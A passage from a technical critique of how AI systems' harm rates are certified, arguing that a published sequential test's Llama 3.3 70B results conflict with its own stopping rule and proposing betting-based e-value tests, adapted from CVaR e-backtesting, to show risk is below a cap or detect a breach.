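In the main experiment, which used Llama 3.3 70B, the limit was 40%, δ was 5% and the maximum was 40 responses. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. It stopped after an average of 9.3, 14.7 and 6.1 responses, respectively. But under the published formula, the system can't accept a prompt before the 17th response or reject one before the 7th, even if every response gets the same mark. The averages for easy and hard questions are below these minimums, so the experiment can't have followed the rule as stated and is not good evidence for it.

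The margin is also too wide for rare harm. Showing that one prompt's risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 350 million valid responses. The result would cover only that prompt, but the cap applies to the whole service.

A test based on betting is much more efficient. The developer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by about 1.00005 after each harmless output, and halves it after each harmful one. If every output has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, given everything before it, the expected score never rises. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can check after every output and reject that hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 20. Reaching 20 takes about 60,000 outputs if all are harmless, and each harmful one adds about 14,000. A system with half the harm rate allowed by the cap needs about 195,000 outputs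 on average, while the fixed test needs 314,000 to pass such a system 95% of the time.

A similar test can detect a breach. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, study a method for finding out whether a bank has underestimated its CVaR. Given a forecast z of the VaR and K of the CVaR, each loss L produces

$$Y=\frac{(L-z)_+}{(1-\alpha)(K-z)},$$

which has a mean of at most 1 if z is correct and the true CVaR is at most K. The tester multiplies the score by 1 − b + bY, where b is a stake between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) develops a version that needs no VaR forecast.

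In the running example, z is 0, so Y is 10,000 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. With b = 0.0001, a harmful output roughly doubles the score and a harmless one reduces it by 0.01%. If the harm rate rises to twice the cap, the alarm goes off after fewer than 100,000 outputs on average, and at ten times the cap it goes off after about 6,000.

Both betting tests remain valid if the harm rate changes over time, but they then support narrower conclusions. Reaching 20 in the first test is evidence that the risk was below the cap for at least some outputs, and reaching 20 in the second is evidence that it was above the cap for at least some. Both tests could therefore reach 20 for a system that was safe last month and is dangerous now.
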